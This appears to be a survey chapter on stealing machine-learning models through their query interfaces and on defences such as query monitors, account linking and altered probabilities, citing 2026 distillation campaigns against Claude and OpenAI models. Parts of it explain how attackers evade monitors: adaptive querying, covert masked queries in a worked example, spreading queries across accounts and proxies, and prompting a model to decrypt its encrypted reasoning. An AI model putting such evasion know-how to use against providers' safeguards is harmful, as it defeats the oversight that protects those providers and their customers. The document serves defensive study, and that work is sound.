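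| 10 | 50 | 18 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 25 | 22 | 1.1 |

If the count restarts in each session, the defence in the last row affects only the final three or four queries of each session. The reduction of 1.1 points had a standard deviation of 1.4 over five repetitions, so it may be due to chance. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across sessions or accounts, but warn that this must be done carefully to avoid flagging honest users. Providers of language models have since reported large networks of fraudulent accounts, so splitting queries across accounts is a practical concern.

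### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Most published detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to avoid the monitor under test. *The Adaptive Arms Race* argues that the trade-off between stopping attacks and serving honest users can be measured reliably only against an attacker who adapts. The monitor Blacklight, for example, rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones. A later attack, OARS, used these rejections as feedback and adjusted its queries until they got through.

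Liu and colleagues ran a small test of two adaptive attackers on a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative. When choosing queries, one attacker penalized those that raised the MMD score. The other chose queries close to the range the monitor accepts.

| Attacker | Detection, 5% attack | Detection, 10% or more | Clone's accuracy | Agreement with original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
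| Not adapted | 84% | 100% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty for MMD | 70% | 100% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Close to accepted range | 78% | 100% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

Both attackers became slightly harder to detect, but their clones were worse. The gain in secrecy is also uncertain, because at the standard setting of 50 windows per test, the drop from 84% to 78% is only three windows. Liu and colleagues say that stronger attackers could search larger pools of queries or paraphrase them, so these results don't show the best an adaptive attacker can do.

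Adapting can also backfire. In one of Dai and Dong's tests, the attacker tried to avoid the planted topics by discarding answers that seemed irrelevant, but it also discarded many useful ones. The defence then reduced agreement by 15.8 points instead of 8.2.

### Karchmer's theorem

*Model Privacy* (2025) argues that proposals for copying models and for preventing it often lack a theoretical foundation. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) supplies part of one, mainly through a negative result on whether a better monitor could stop such copying.

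An observational defence is one that tries to detect copying by analysing the distribution of a customer's queries. All the monitors described so far roughly fit this definition. Karchmer considers two properties that such a defence should have:

- **Completeness** means that honest customers can use the model freely.
- **Soundness** means that the defence catches attackers and prevents them from copying the model.

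A monitor that never raises an alarm is complete, and one that blocks everybody is sound, but neither is useful. A monitor with both properties could protect some models from being copied. Suppose honest customers send random inputs, and the model is too complicated for anyone to learn from random inputs and the model's answers. If the monitor blocked everything that didn't look random, the queries that got through wouldn't be enough to make a copy.

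Karchmer's main theorem is that this plan fails for an important class of models, those that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. For these models, no efficient observational defence with a basic form of completeness can also be sound, unless a standard assumption in cryptography is false. A decision tree computes its answer by checking a series of conditions on the input, such as whether the third bit is 1. "Polynomial size" means that the tree grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of input bits n, such as n², and "efficient" limits the monitor's running time in the same way.

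The assumption concerns a problem called learning parity with noise. Somebody secretly picks some positions in a string of n bits. You see random strings and learn for each whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd (answer 1) or even (answer 0), but a certain share of the answers are wrong, and you have to find the positions. If all the answers were right, you could do this quickly by solving linear equations, but nobody knows an efficient method that works despite the errors, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the problem's difficulty. Karchmer's theorem needs the subexponential version of the assumption, under which the problem stays hard even for algorithms allowed to run considerably longer than polynomial time.

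### Covert learning

The theorem builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021), which studies whether someone can learn from queries that an observer watches without the observer learning the same thing. Its example is a biologist whose experiments are public. The paper requires that an efficient observer be unable to distinguish the learner's queries and answers from ones produced with random examples alone, so the observer gains nothing beyond what random examples would have revealed.

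An attacker can evade a query monitor by masking each query. Suppose the hidden function gives the parity of the first and fourth bits of a six-bit string, and the attacker wants to know whether the first bit matters. A monitor would flag the query 100000 as suspicious, so the attacker first sends some random strings, then sends the sum of 100000 and two of those strings, added bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0.

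| String | Bits | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random string A | 110010 | 1 |
| Random string B | 101110 | 0 |
| A + B | 011100 | not sent |
| The same with the fifth bit flipped as noise | 011110 | not sent |
| Masked query, after adding 100000 | 111110 | 0 |

The parity of a sum of strings is the sum of their parities, so the attacker can remove the mask by adding the answers to A and B to the answer to the masked query. This gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the first bit matters. The result would have been wrong if the noise had flipped the first or fourth bit, but the attacker can repeat the question with different masks and take the majority answer. The monitor has no record of which random strings went into the mask or which bits the noise flipped. The full method uses many more strings, and telling its masked queries from random ones would require solving a form of the parity problem.

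For decision trees, the attacker can't recover each answer separately, so it combines all the answers to find which parities are most strongly related to the tree's output, then builds an approximation of the tree from those parities. Canetti and Karchmer proved that this works under the subexponential assumption. A monitor that accepts honest customers with random inputs therefore has to accept this attacker too. According to Karchmer, the attack works against any defence of this type, and the attacker doesn't need to know which one the provider uses or to adapt its queries to the answers.

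*Locally Covert Learning* (Holmgren and Jawale, 2023) studies a weaker requirement, in which the learner divides its queries among several servers. The method limits what the servers can learn by cooperating, provided at least one stays out. A recognition provider receives all the queries, so this would probably help an attacker only if the provider failed to link the attacker's accounts.

### What the theorem does not show about recognizers

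Canetti and Karchmer's decision-tree method sends queries that look like uniformly random bits. As photographs, these would look like television static. Customers of a traffic-sign service don't send static, so a monitor can block it without inconveniencing them. Karchmer extends covert learning to some other distributions, but only for functions that depend on very few variables, and only when each input variable is independent of the others, which is far from true of neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

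The theorem also doesn't give the number of queries needed to copy any particular model, and a number that grows polynomially can still be impossibly large. To learn a parity function on n-bit inputs, for example, the learner begins by requesting n random examples. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, so this first step would take 24,576 queries, even though a parity is much simpler than an image recognizer.

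Deep networks can represent decision trees, so the theorem counts against any claim that a monitor provably protects every possible network, whatever queries honest customers send. It doesn't rule out a good monitor for one traffic-sign classifier with known kinds of customers. It also doesn't cover evidence from outside the queries, such as payment details that link two accounts.

For recognizers, the theorem is in one way less worrying than the ordinary attacks, because covert learning is useful only if random examples aren't enough to learn the model. Ordinary photographs paired with the original's answers are often enough to train a good clone of an image recognizer, so the camera maker doesn't need cryptography.

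### Bounds for monitors that look for similar queries

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived bounds for monitors that flag a query if it is too similar to an earlier one. They studied attackers who try to make adversarial examples by sending many slightly altered versions of one picture to find out which changes affect the model's answer.

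In their simplest model, a picture is a list of numbers, each close to a whole number. The monitor rounds them and flags the picture if the rounded list matches an earlier one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β to each number. If the list contains only one number and m is the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction, then:

detection rate ≤ 1 − m × (1 − false-alarm rate)

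| β | m | Highest detection rate, 1% false alarms | Highest detection rate, 10% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 95% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 31.7% | 69% | 71% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 39% | 44% |

Larger alterations are harder to detect, and accepting more false alarms raises the limit on the detection rate only slightly. For longer lists, the published formula uses the probability that the noise exceeds 0.5 for every number. The proof requires the noise to exceed 0.5 for only one number, so the true limit is much lower. With ten numbers, β at 0.5 and 1% false alarms, the published formula gives a limit of over 99.99%, while the corrected formula gives about 3%.

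Hooda and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the detection rate of monitors that compare embeddings, but it is of little use for small alterations. The bound is well below 100% only if the alterations often move a picture farther than the average distance between two unrelated pictures. In the earlier PRADA example, the altered stop signs were at a distance of 2 from their originals, while the photographs were at least 8 apart, so the bound would not rule out a monitor that detects every altered sign.

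Their experiments, which are more informative, tested the similarity measures from Blacklight and another monitor, PIHA, on up to a million images. Every increase in detection came with more false alarms. Larger alterations made this trade-off worse for the monitor, but they also gave the attacker poorer information about which changes affect the model's answer.

Attackers who use Jacobian-based augmentation also send near-copies of earlier queries, so a similar trade-off probably applies to monitors that check for this method. The bounds don't apply to attackers who send unrelated natural photographs, because those photographs aren't altered versions of earlier queries.

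### Raising the price of a copy

Defenders can reply that a monitor is still worth having if it makes copying harder. Juuti and colleagues estimate that an attacker who hides from PRADA with cover traffic needs 4 to 11 times as many queries in total. Hooda and colleagues note that SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts. The adaptive attackers in Liu and colleagues' test produced clones that were about nine percentage points less accurate. A provider can also charge more for queries or make the customer's computer do extra work for each answer, as Dziedzic and colleagues propose.

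How much a query monitor helps depends on what the attacker lacks. A few more dollars for queries won't deter a company that wants a commercial recognizer, but having to open dozens of accounts with separate payment details might. An attacker with good pictures of its own needs neither extra queries nor extra accounts. A monitor poorly suited to the attack may barely hinder it. When Dai and Dong tested PRADA against their attack on medical questions, the clone's agreement with the original was 61.8%, compared with 62.3% without a defence.

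## Linking accounts: what providers reported in 2026

An attacker who splits 1,000 photographs evenly among 20 accounts sends only 50 from each, too few for PRADA to calculate a score. To examine the photographs together, the provider has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker. The public evidence on how to do this comes from companies that sell language models. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of using thousands of accounts to collect training data. They call this distillation, a general term for training one model on another's answers, which is legitimate if the original model's owner agrees. Both companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and neither has published a test set that outsiders could use to check its detection and false-alarm rates.

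### Joining accounts into a group

Suppose the camera maker opens 20 accounts and sends 75 photographs a day from each. Liu and colleagues' MMD monitor uses windows of 1,500 queries, so one account would take 20 days to fill a window. If the provider notices that all 20 accounts pay with the same two cards and stop sending at the same minute, it can pool their queries and fill a window in a day with only the camera maker's photographs. Pooling would also let SEAT find pairs of similar photographs that the camera maker had split between accounts.

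One way to form such groups is to treat each account as a point in a graph and link any two that share a telling detail, such as a payment card, a network address, a rented server or an unusual schedule. A group consists of all the accounts connected by a chain of links. If A and B share a card, and B and C share a server, all three are in the same group even if A and C have nothing in common.

Linking accounts by shared details can fail when unrelated accounts match by chance. A service with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million pairs. If a detail matches by chance in one pair out of a thousand, it creates about 50,000 false links, so each account has about ten. If these links fall at random, they merge nearly all the accounts into one group. Requiring a match on two independent details, each with that rate of chance matches, reduces the false links to about 50. But many details aren't independent.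 For example, customers in the same city may share both a mobile network and working hours.

A shared credit card is therefore stronger evidence of a link than a shared IP address, because a mobile network can give thousands of strangers the same address, but strangers rarely share a card. Accounts that are correctly linked may still be innocent. The regional offices of a haulage company, for example, may share a card, a server and a schedule, so the provider still has to test the group's pooled queries for signs of copying.

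That test won't help if the camera maker sends genuine street photographs, which look like other customers' queries. The links between its accounts may then be the best evidence. A customer who opens 20 accounts under unrelated names but pays for them with two cards seems to be hiding something, although it could be dodging a usage limit or claiming free trials instead of copying the model.

### Three campaigns against Claude

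Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described three campaigns against the company's language model, Claude. Together they involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Accused company | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata |
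| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's product plans |

The average across the campaigns is about 670 exchanges per account, but the campaigns differed widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies more than 3,400 exchanges per account. A limit on each account's volume would have caught some of these campaigns sooner than others.

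Shared payments and coordinated timing help show that accounts belong together, but not who controls them. To identify the companies, Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't judge how many of the 24,000 accounts had strong links to the accused companies.

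Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. This is a problem for account linking, because a provider may correctly find that the 20,000 accounts share infrastructure but still have a group containing many unrelated customers' queries. If only a small share of the group's queries comes from the attacker, the window test has the same dilution problem as in mixed traffic.

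The provider can then divide the group by what the accounts send. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt is harmless, but Anthropic saw hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations on prompts like this tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Linked accounts may also reveal their connection by how they react to the provider's actions. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models, but separate businesses would probably not all switch so quickly.

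Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot's campaign targeted computer vision, among other abilities. This is the part of the report most relevant to recognition services, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the 3.4 million exchanges involved images or what the attackers asked about them, so the report can't be used to work out how many queries someone would need to copy an image recognizer.

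### Thousands of accounts with a few requests each

Accounts used to copy a model may each send only a few requests, as in a case OpenAI reported from July 2026. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users, about four per user. It then searched for related patterns in prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which it says it had fully disrupted by July 28. These figures are from OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, as reported in the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

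A monitor that waits for 100 queries from one account would have missed these users. OpenAI could start from so few requests because the requests were odd. The operators wanted the model's hidden reasoning, the working notes it writes before it answers, which OpenAI sends to customers only in encrypted form. They copied encrypted notes from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt and transcribe them. Ordinary customers have little reason to do that, but a recognition provider could learn nothing about a customer's intent from four photographs of stop signs.

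In September, Anthropic reported another campaign that spread its requests across many accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day.

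A rival sign-reading service could copy a recognizer by forwarding its customers' photographs to it, returning the answers to the customers and keeping the pairs for training. This copying would be particularly hard to detect from the photographs. They would come from real customers' cameras, so a monitor that compares them with ordinary traffic would find little unusual. Shared payments or servers could still link the accounts.

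By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes using automatic classifiers together with investigations into coordinated activity. These counts measure OpenAI's effort, not its accuracy, because they include any honest accounts it blocked by mistake.

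### Anthropic's October figures

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%, citing "early evidence". According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company had restricted the movement of reasoning data between accounts, introduced a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and used bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries against persistent abusers.

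A two-stage classifier saves computing time by running a fast first classifier on everything and a slower, more accurate one only on what the first flags. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains this design for a different safeguard, one against harmful answers. The first stage can raise a fair number of false alarms if the second stage rejects most of them. In an invented example, if the first flags 5% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.1%. However, the second stage can't catch an attack that the first misses.

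Anthropic says the real classifier's false-alarm rate is under 0.1%. If that is the share of honest accounts blocked, fewer than one honest customer in a thousand is affected. But it could be the share of honest requests blocked, in which case the classifier could still wrongly block a regular customer from time to time.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes). This fall of 90 to 99% isn't a detection rate either. Some of it may come from the restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts, which work even if Anthropic doesn't know who is copying. Anthropic also can't count what undetected distillers collected, so if some changed their methods and escaped notice, the measured fall would be larger than the real one.

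Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic's claims rest on internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long its defences will withstand new techniques. Anthropic also says that it banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began, and turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Giving up revenue suggests that Anthropic trusts its detections, but doesn't show that they were correct.

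### The US government's warning signs

In September, three US security agencies published their own advice in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses six companies: the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Besides unusual prompts and networks, it tells providers to watch for three patterns of use:

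- high usage relative to the price of the subscription
- maximum usage as soon as an account opens
- traffic on the scale of a large company

The first pattern follows from the agencies' claim that the accused companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The second is suspicious because a new customer usually tests a service before relying on it. But a mapping company that has just switched from a competing service may send a million old photographs as fast as the new one allows.

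The agencies also describe software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks the first. These switches could help a provider link accounts. If a previously quiet account starts sending similar queries within seconds of another being blocked, the same operator may control both. On a busy service this could easily happen once by chance, but ten times in a row would be hard to explain as coincidence.

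Some attackers buy access through cloud companies or resellers that remove information about the user, so the model provider may not see the details it needs to link accounts. An attacker who sends 200 queries through each of five sellers may look like a small customer to all of them. The agencies therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records. They also advise altering the answers given to suspected attackers.

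### Replies and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on September 9. It said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI had not yet published its case, so the denial doesn't cover the specific claims about accounts. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October accusations.

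OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot but said it was unclear whether all the operators were one actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". This is plausible, since publishing the signals would help attackers avoid them, but it also means outsiders cannot verify the attribution.

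Anthropic has a political interest as well as a commercial one. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, and in its February report Anthropic presents the campaigns as an argument for such restrictions. This is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the account false.

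The number of queries is also a poor guide to how much the accused companies gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that two of the campaigns Anthropic described could have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them from MiniMax's campaign, and that this would be enough to improve a model meaningfully. But it calls quantity a crude measure, because training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse.

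### Which signals a recognition service can use

Many of these signals don't depend on what the customer sends, so a recognition service could use them too.

| Signal | Use for a recognizer | Possible innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared payment method | Same as for language models | Branches of one company |
| Shared address or servers | Same | A mobile network or cloud host |
| Coordinated timing | Same | Lorries upload their pictures when a shift ends |
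| High usage for the price | Same, if the attack needs many queries | A busy customer on the wrong plan |
| Maximum usage from a new account | Same | A backlog from a previous provider |
| Repeated prompt structure | Needs a substitute, such as image size or file format | Customers with the same camera |
| Requests for written reasoning | None | Not applicable |

Image files may contain clues that link accounts, even though photographs have no wording to compare. If 20 supposedly unrelated accounts send pictures with the same unusual dimensions and compression settings, they may be using the same preparation software. For speech, the provider could compare sampling rates or how recordings were cut. These are untested suggestions, and an attacker could easily vary the settings from account to account.

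Anthropic's October figures can't serve as a forecast for a traffic-sign service. Anthropic's classifier is designed to detect attempts to extract written reasoning, but a traffic-sign service returns only a label or probabilities, and someone copying its model requests the same outputs as honest customers.

Copying a recognizer may also take far fewer queries. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* mentions a campaign of over 100,000 requests against Google's Gemini model, about as many as Juuti and colleagues used for each traffic-sign clone. But with a pre-trained model and suitable pictures, 1,000 queries can be enough for a fairly faithful copy of a small image classifier. Five employees of the camera maker could send that many by each opening an account with their own card and phone and submitting 20 photographs a day for ten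 days. They wouldn't need a proxy network or come near a usage limit, so a provider might not link their accounts even if it can find a network of 20,000.

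## Setting the alarm, choosing a response and counting the cost

A provider has to decide how suspicious an account must look to justify a response, and what that response should be. Both decisions depend heavily on how rare attackers are.

### Twenty copying accounts among 100,000

Suppose the traffic-sign service has 100,000 accounts and 20 of them are being used to copy the model. The monitor flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest. If it checks every account once, it raises 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.018%.

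A provider would struggle to confirm that a monitor is that good. If a test on n honest accounts produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 0.018%, the provider would need to test about 16,700 honest accounts without a single alarm. Liu and colleagues tested their MMD monitor on 2,100 honest windows, so even a result with no false alarms would have been compatible with a rate of 0.14%.

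Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the monitor checks every account daily and the results are independent, it flags 1 − 0.999^30, or 2.96%, of the honest accounts at least once in thirty days, which is about 2,960 accounts. It would almost certainly flag all 20 copying accounts too, but they would make up less than 1% of those flagged.

In practice, the results wouldn't be independent from one day to the next. If a haulage company's infrared pictures look suspicious on Monday, they probably will on Tuesday too. In the extreme case, the same 100 honest customers would cause all the false alarms every day. The provider would then upset far fewer customers, but those customers could hardly use the service.

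Suppose a second-stage review confirms 95% of the copying accounts that reach it and wrongly confirms 2% of the honest ones.

| | Copying accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Copying accounts confirmed | Honest accounts confirmed | Confirmed accounts that are copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One check | 18 | 100 | 17 | 2 | 90% |
| Thirty independent checks | 20 | 2,960 | 19 | 59 | 24% |

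The review makes the alarms fairly reliable after one check, but after thirty checks, three out of four confirmed alarms still involve honest accounts. The review needs evidence that the monitor hasn't already used, such as payment records or a phone call to the customer. If it only compares the pictures with the training data again, the haulage company will probably fail both stages.

### Weighing missed copies against false alarms

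The provider can compare different settings by estimating what each would cost:

expected cost = (missed copies × loss per copy) + (false alarms × harm of the response) + running cost

The loss per copy is the hardest part to estimate. *Model Privacy* compares the attacker's costs instead, dividing the cost of building a model from independently collected data by the cost of building one from the provider's answers. Suppose the camera maker could label 20,000 photographs at five cents each, for $1,000, or send 5,000 queries at a tenth of a cent each, for $5. The ratio is 200. If a defence forced the camera maker to send ten times as many queries, labelling would still cost 20 times as much as copying. The provider's loss could be much larger than the $995 the camera maker would save without the defence, for example if customers leave for a cheaper rival.

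The harm of a false alarm depends on the response. In the next example, each of the 20 copying accounts belongs to a different attacker, and a successful copy costs the provider $10,000. Closing an account stops the copying but costs $500 if the customer was honest. A milder response halves the loss from a copy and costs an honest customer $1. These figures are invented, and the totals leave out running costs.

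| Alarm setting | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Total cost, closing accounts | Total cost, mild response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 10 | $85,000 | $140,010 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | $70,000 | $110,100 |
| Sensitive | 98% | 2% | 2,000 | $1,004,000 | $104,000 |

The medium setting is better for a provider that closes accounts. The sensitive setting would stop 1.6 more copies on average, saving $16,000, but the additional false alarms would cost $950,000. With the mild response, switching from medium to sensitive saves $8,000 and costs $1,900, so the sensitive setting is better.

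The mild response costs more overall because it only weakens the copies. The provider can lower the total to about $64,000 by closing the accounts that the medium setting flags and using the mild response for those that only the sensitive setting flags.

When a provider closes an account, attackers keep every answer collected so far and learn that something about their queries was suspicious, which helps them plan the next attempt. A provider might therefore prefer to leave the account open and give it answers that are less useful for training.

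### Hard labels, rounding and poisoned probabilities

The simplest way to give an attacker less to learn from is to return only hard labels, or to round probabilities to one decimal place. The provider can do this for every customer, without monitoring queries.

Prediction poisoning instead returns misleading probabilities. When an attacker trains a clone on an answer, the training algorithm calculates a gradient to determine how to adjust the clone's weights. MAD ("maximizing angular deviation") chooses false probabilities that turn this adjustment as far as possible from the correct direction. It leaves the most likely class unchanged, so a customer who only wants to know which sign is pictured gets the same answer.

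Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on four image classifiers in *ModelGuard* and proposed two of their own. ModelGuard-W makes the probabilities as misleading as possible within a fixed limit, and ModelGuard-S replaces similar sets of probabilities with one shared set. The attacker sent 50,000 unrelated natural photographs and trained a clone with the same design as the original.

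Tang and colleagues measured the change to an answer by adding up the absolute changes to its probabilities. Suppose the original gives "stop" 0.51, "yield" 0.48 and the other signs 0.01 in total. A hard label changes these to 1, 0 and 0, a total change of 0.49 + 0.48 + 0.01 = 0.98. The largest possible total is 2. They set a limit of 1 for MAD and both versions of ModelGuard.

The next table gives the accuracy of the clone of a 200-species bird classifier. The original classifier was 82.2% accurate. Adaptive misinformation, in the fourth row, gives wrong answers to unfamiliar pictures. D-DAE is an attack that trains a network to recover the true probabilities from the altered ones.

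| Response | Answers used as received | D-DAE | Most successful attack tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Rounding | 63.3% | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| MAD | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| Hard labels | 49.1% | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 45.5% | 55.6% |

An attacker can get around ModelGuard-W, which has the best results in the first two columns, by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the most likely class. The resulting clone has 49.1% accuracy. This works against any response that leaves the most likely class unchanged, so no such response can protect the model better than hard labels do.

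The last column shows what can happen when the attacker knows exactly how the provider alters its answers. In most rows, the most successful attack uses a lookup table. The attacker takes many possible sets of probabilities, applies the provider's method to each, and records the result. When an altered answer arrives, the attacker finds all the recorded sets that produce it and averages them. This attack almost completely undid MAD's effect on the clone's accuracy.

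These results probably make the defences look weaker than they are. A complete table would be enormous, so Tang and colleagues filled theirs with probabilities close to the true ones. A real attacker wouldn't know the true probabilities and couldn't narrow the search this way. But D-DAE, which didn't use them, still raised the accuracy of the clone trained on MAD's answers from 49.9% to 60.9%.

Adding fresh random noise to each answer doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can send the same picture repeatedly and average the answers until most of the noise cancels out.

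All these methods were much less effective on CIFAR-10. The most successful attacks produced clones that were between 85.4% and 87.9% accurate, whichever response the provider used, if any. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so an attacker can get most of the information it needs from the hard label alone. The traffic-sign service has 43 classes, so it would probably benefit more than the CIFAR-10 classifier but less than the bird classifier.

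### What ModelGuard-S keeps for honest customers

ModelGuard-S keeps a list of representative answers for each class. When the original model produces a new set of probabilities, ModelGuard-S returns the first representative whose total difference from that set is within the limit. If there is none, ModelGuard-S adds the new set to the list.

Suppose the limit is 0.2 and the service has only three classes:

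| Photograph | True probabilities | Difference from first representative | Answer returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | none yet | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

The attacker can't tell from the second answer whether the true probability of the first class was 0.90, 0.84 or something in between. Tang and colleagues prove that the more uncertainty the returned answers leave about the true ones, the larger the average error of any recovery method must be.

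ModelGuard-S uses the first suitable representative rather than the nearest. This matters because the nearest can change as the list grows, so the same photograph might get a different answer later, and the attacker could learn from the difference. When Tang and colleagues tried the nearest-representative rule and sent the same 50,000 pictures twice, between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the classifier. Averaging the two answers to each of these pictures brought the attacker noticeably closer to the true probabilities.

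ModelGuard-S protected the four classifiers about as well as hard labels did against the most successful attack, and it still gives customers usable probabilities. Some customers use the highest probability to recognize pictures that the model wasn't trained for, such as a photograph with no sign in it. Tang and colleagues measured how often this probability is higher for a familiar picture than for an unfamiliar one. With hard labels, the rate is 50%, no better than chance. With ModelGuard-S, it was at least 80% for limits up to 0.75, and for most classifiers it stayed above 70% for limits up to 1.5.

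### Wrong answers for suspicious accounts

To protect a model better than hard labels do, a service has to return some wrong labels. Giving wrong labels to every customer would be unacceptable, so these defences try to give them only to attackers.

Adaptive misinformation checks each picture separately. If the picture looks unlike the training data, the answer comes partly or wholly from a second model that the provider trained to be wrong. When the attacker used only the labels, this reduced the bird clone's accuracy to 27.3%, from 49.1% with correct labels. But it also treated some ordinary test pictures as unfamiliar, which lowered accuracy for honest customers by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points across the four classifiers.

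*QUEEN*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), is a defence that tracks how much a customer's queries could reveal about each class. It maps each picture to a point in two dimensions and treats the area around the centre of a class as the most informative. Each new picture that falls in this area covers a small circle of it. When the circles cover more than a set share of the area, the service starts falsifying its answers to new pictures there. It estimates what a clone would currently answer and chooses probabilities that should push the clone's training in the opposite direction. For pictures far from the centre, the service distorts the probabilities from the beginning but keeps the most likely class the same.

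On CIFAR-10, QUEEN reduced a clone's accuracy from 87.4% to 10.0%, the same as guessing, if the attacker used the answers as received. An attacker could mostly undo the defence by discarding the probabilities and keeping only the most likely class, which produced a clone with 81.2% accuracy. With the lookup table, the clone reached 84.2%. QUEEN also lowered the original model's accuracy for honest customers from 92.7% to 90.0%.

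D-ADD returns random labels, so an attacker can't recover the true answer from them. Mei and colleagues compared D-ADD with adaptive misinformation and two other defences against Knockoff Nets. The clone of the CIFAR-10 classifier was 87.1% accurate without a defence, 77.2% with adaptive misinformation and 12.4% with D-ADD. D-ADD was just as effective against the data-free attack that used only hard labels.

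Mei and colleagues let the provider set the alarm threshold by choosing how much accuracy on test pictures it is willing to lose. They say the worst loss in their experiments was less than 0.1%, but their results show losses of up to 0.37 percentage points.

Even correct averages can be misleading, because a monitor that judges accounts may concentrate its mistakes on a few customers. If 400 of the traffic-sign service's 100,000 customers received only random labels and everyone else was unaffected, the service would be useless to those 400, but average accuracy would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points.

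An attacker may also notice the random labels. D-ADD, as published, returns a random label each time, so an attacker could upload the same photograph several times and see whether the answer changes. A provider could prevent this by calculating the false label from the photograph and a secret key, so the same photograph always gets the same wrong answer. The attacker could still test the service with a few photographs whose correct labels they know.

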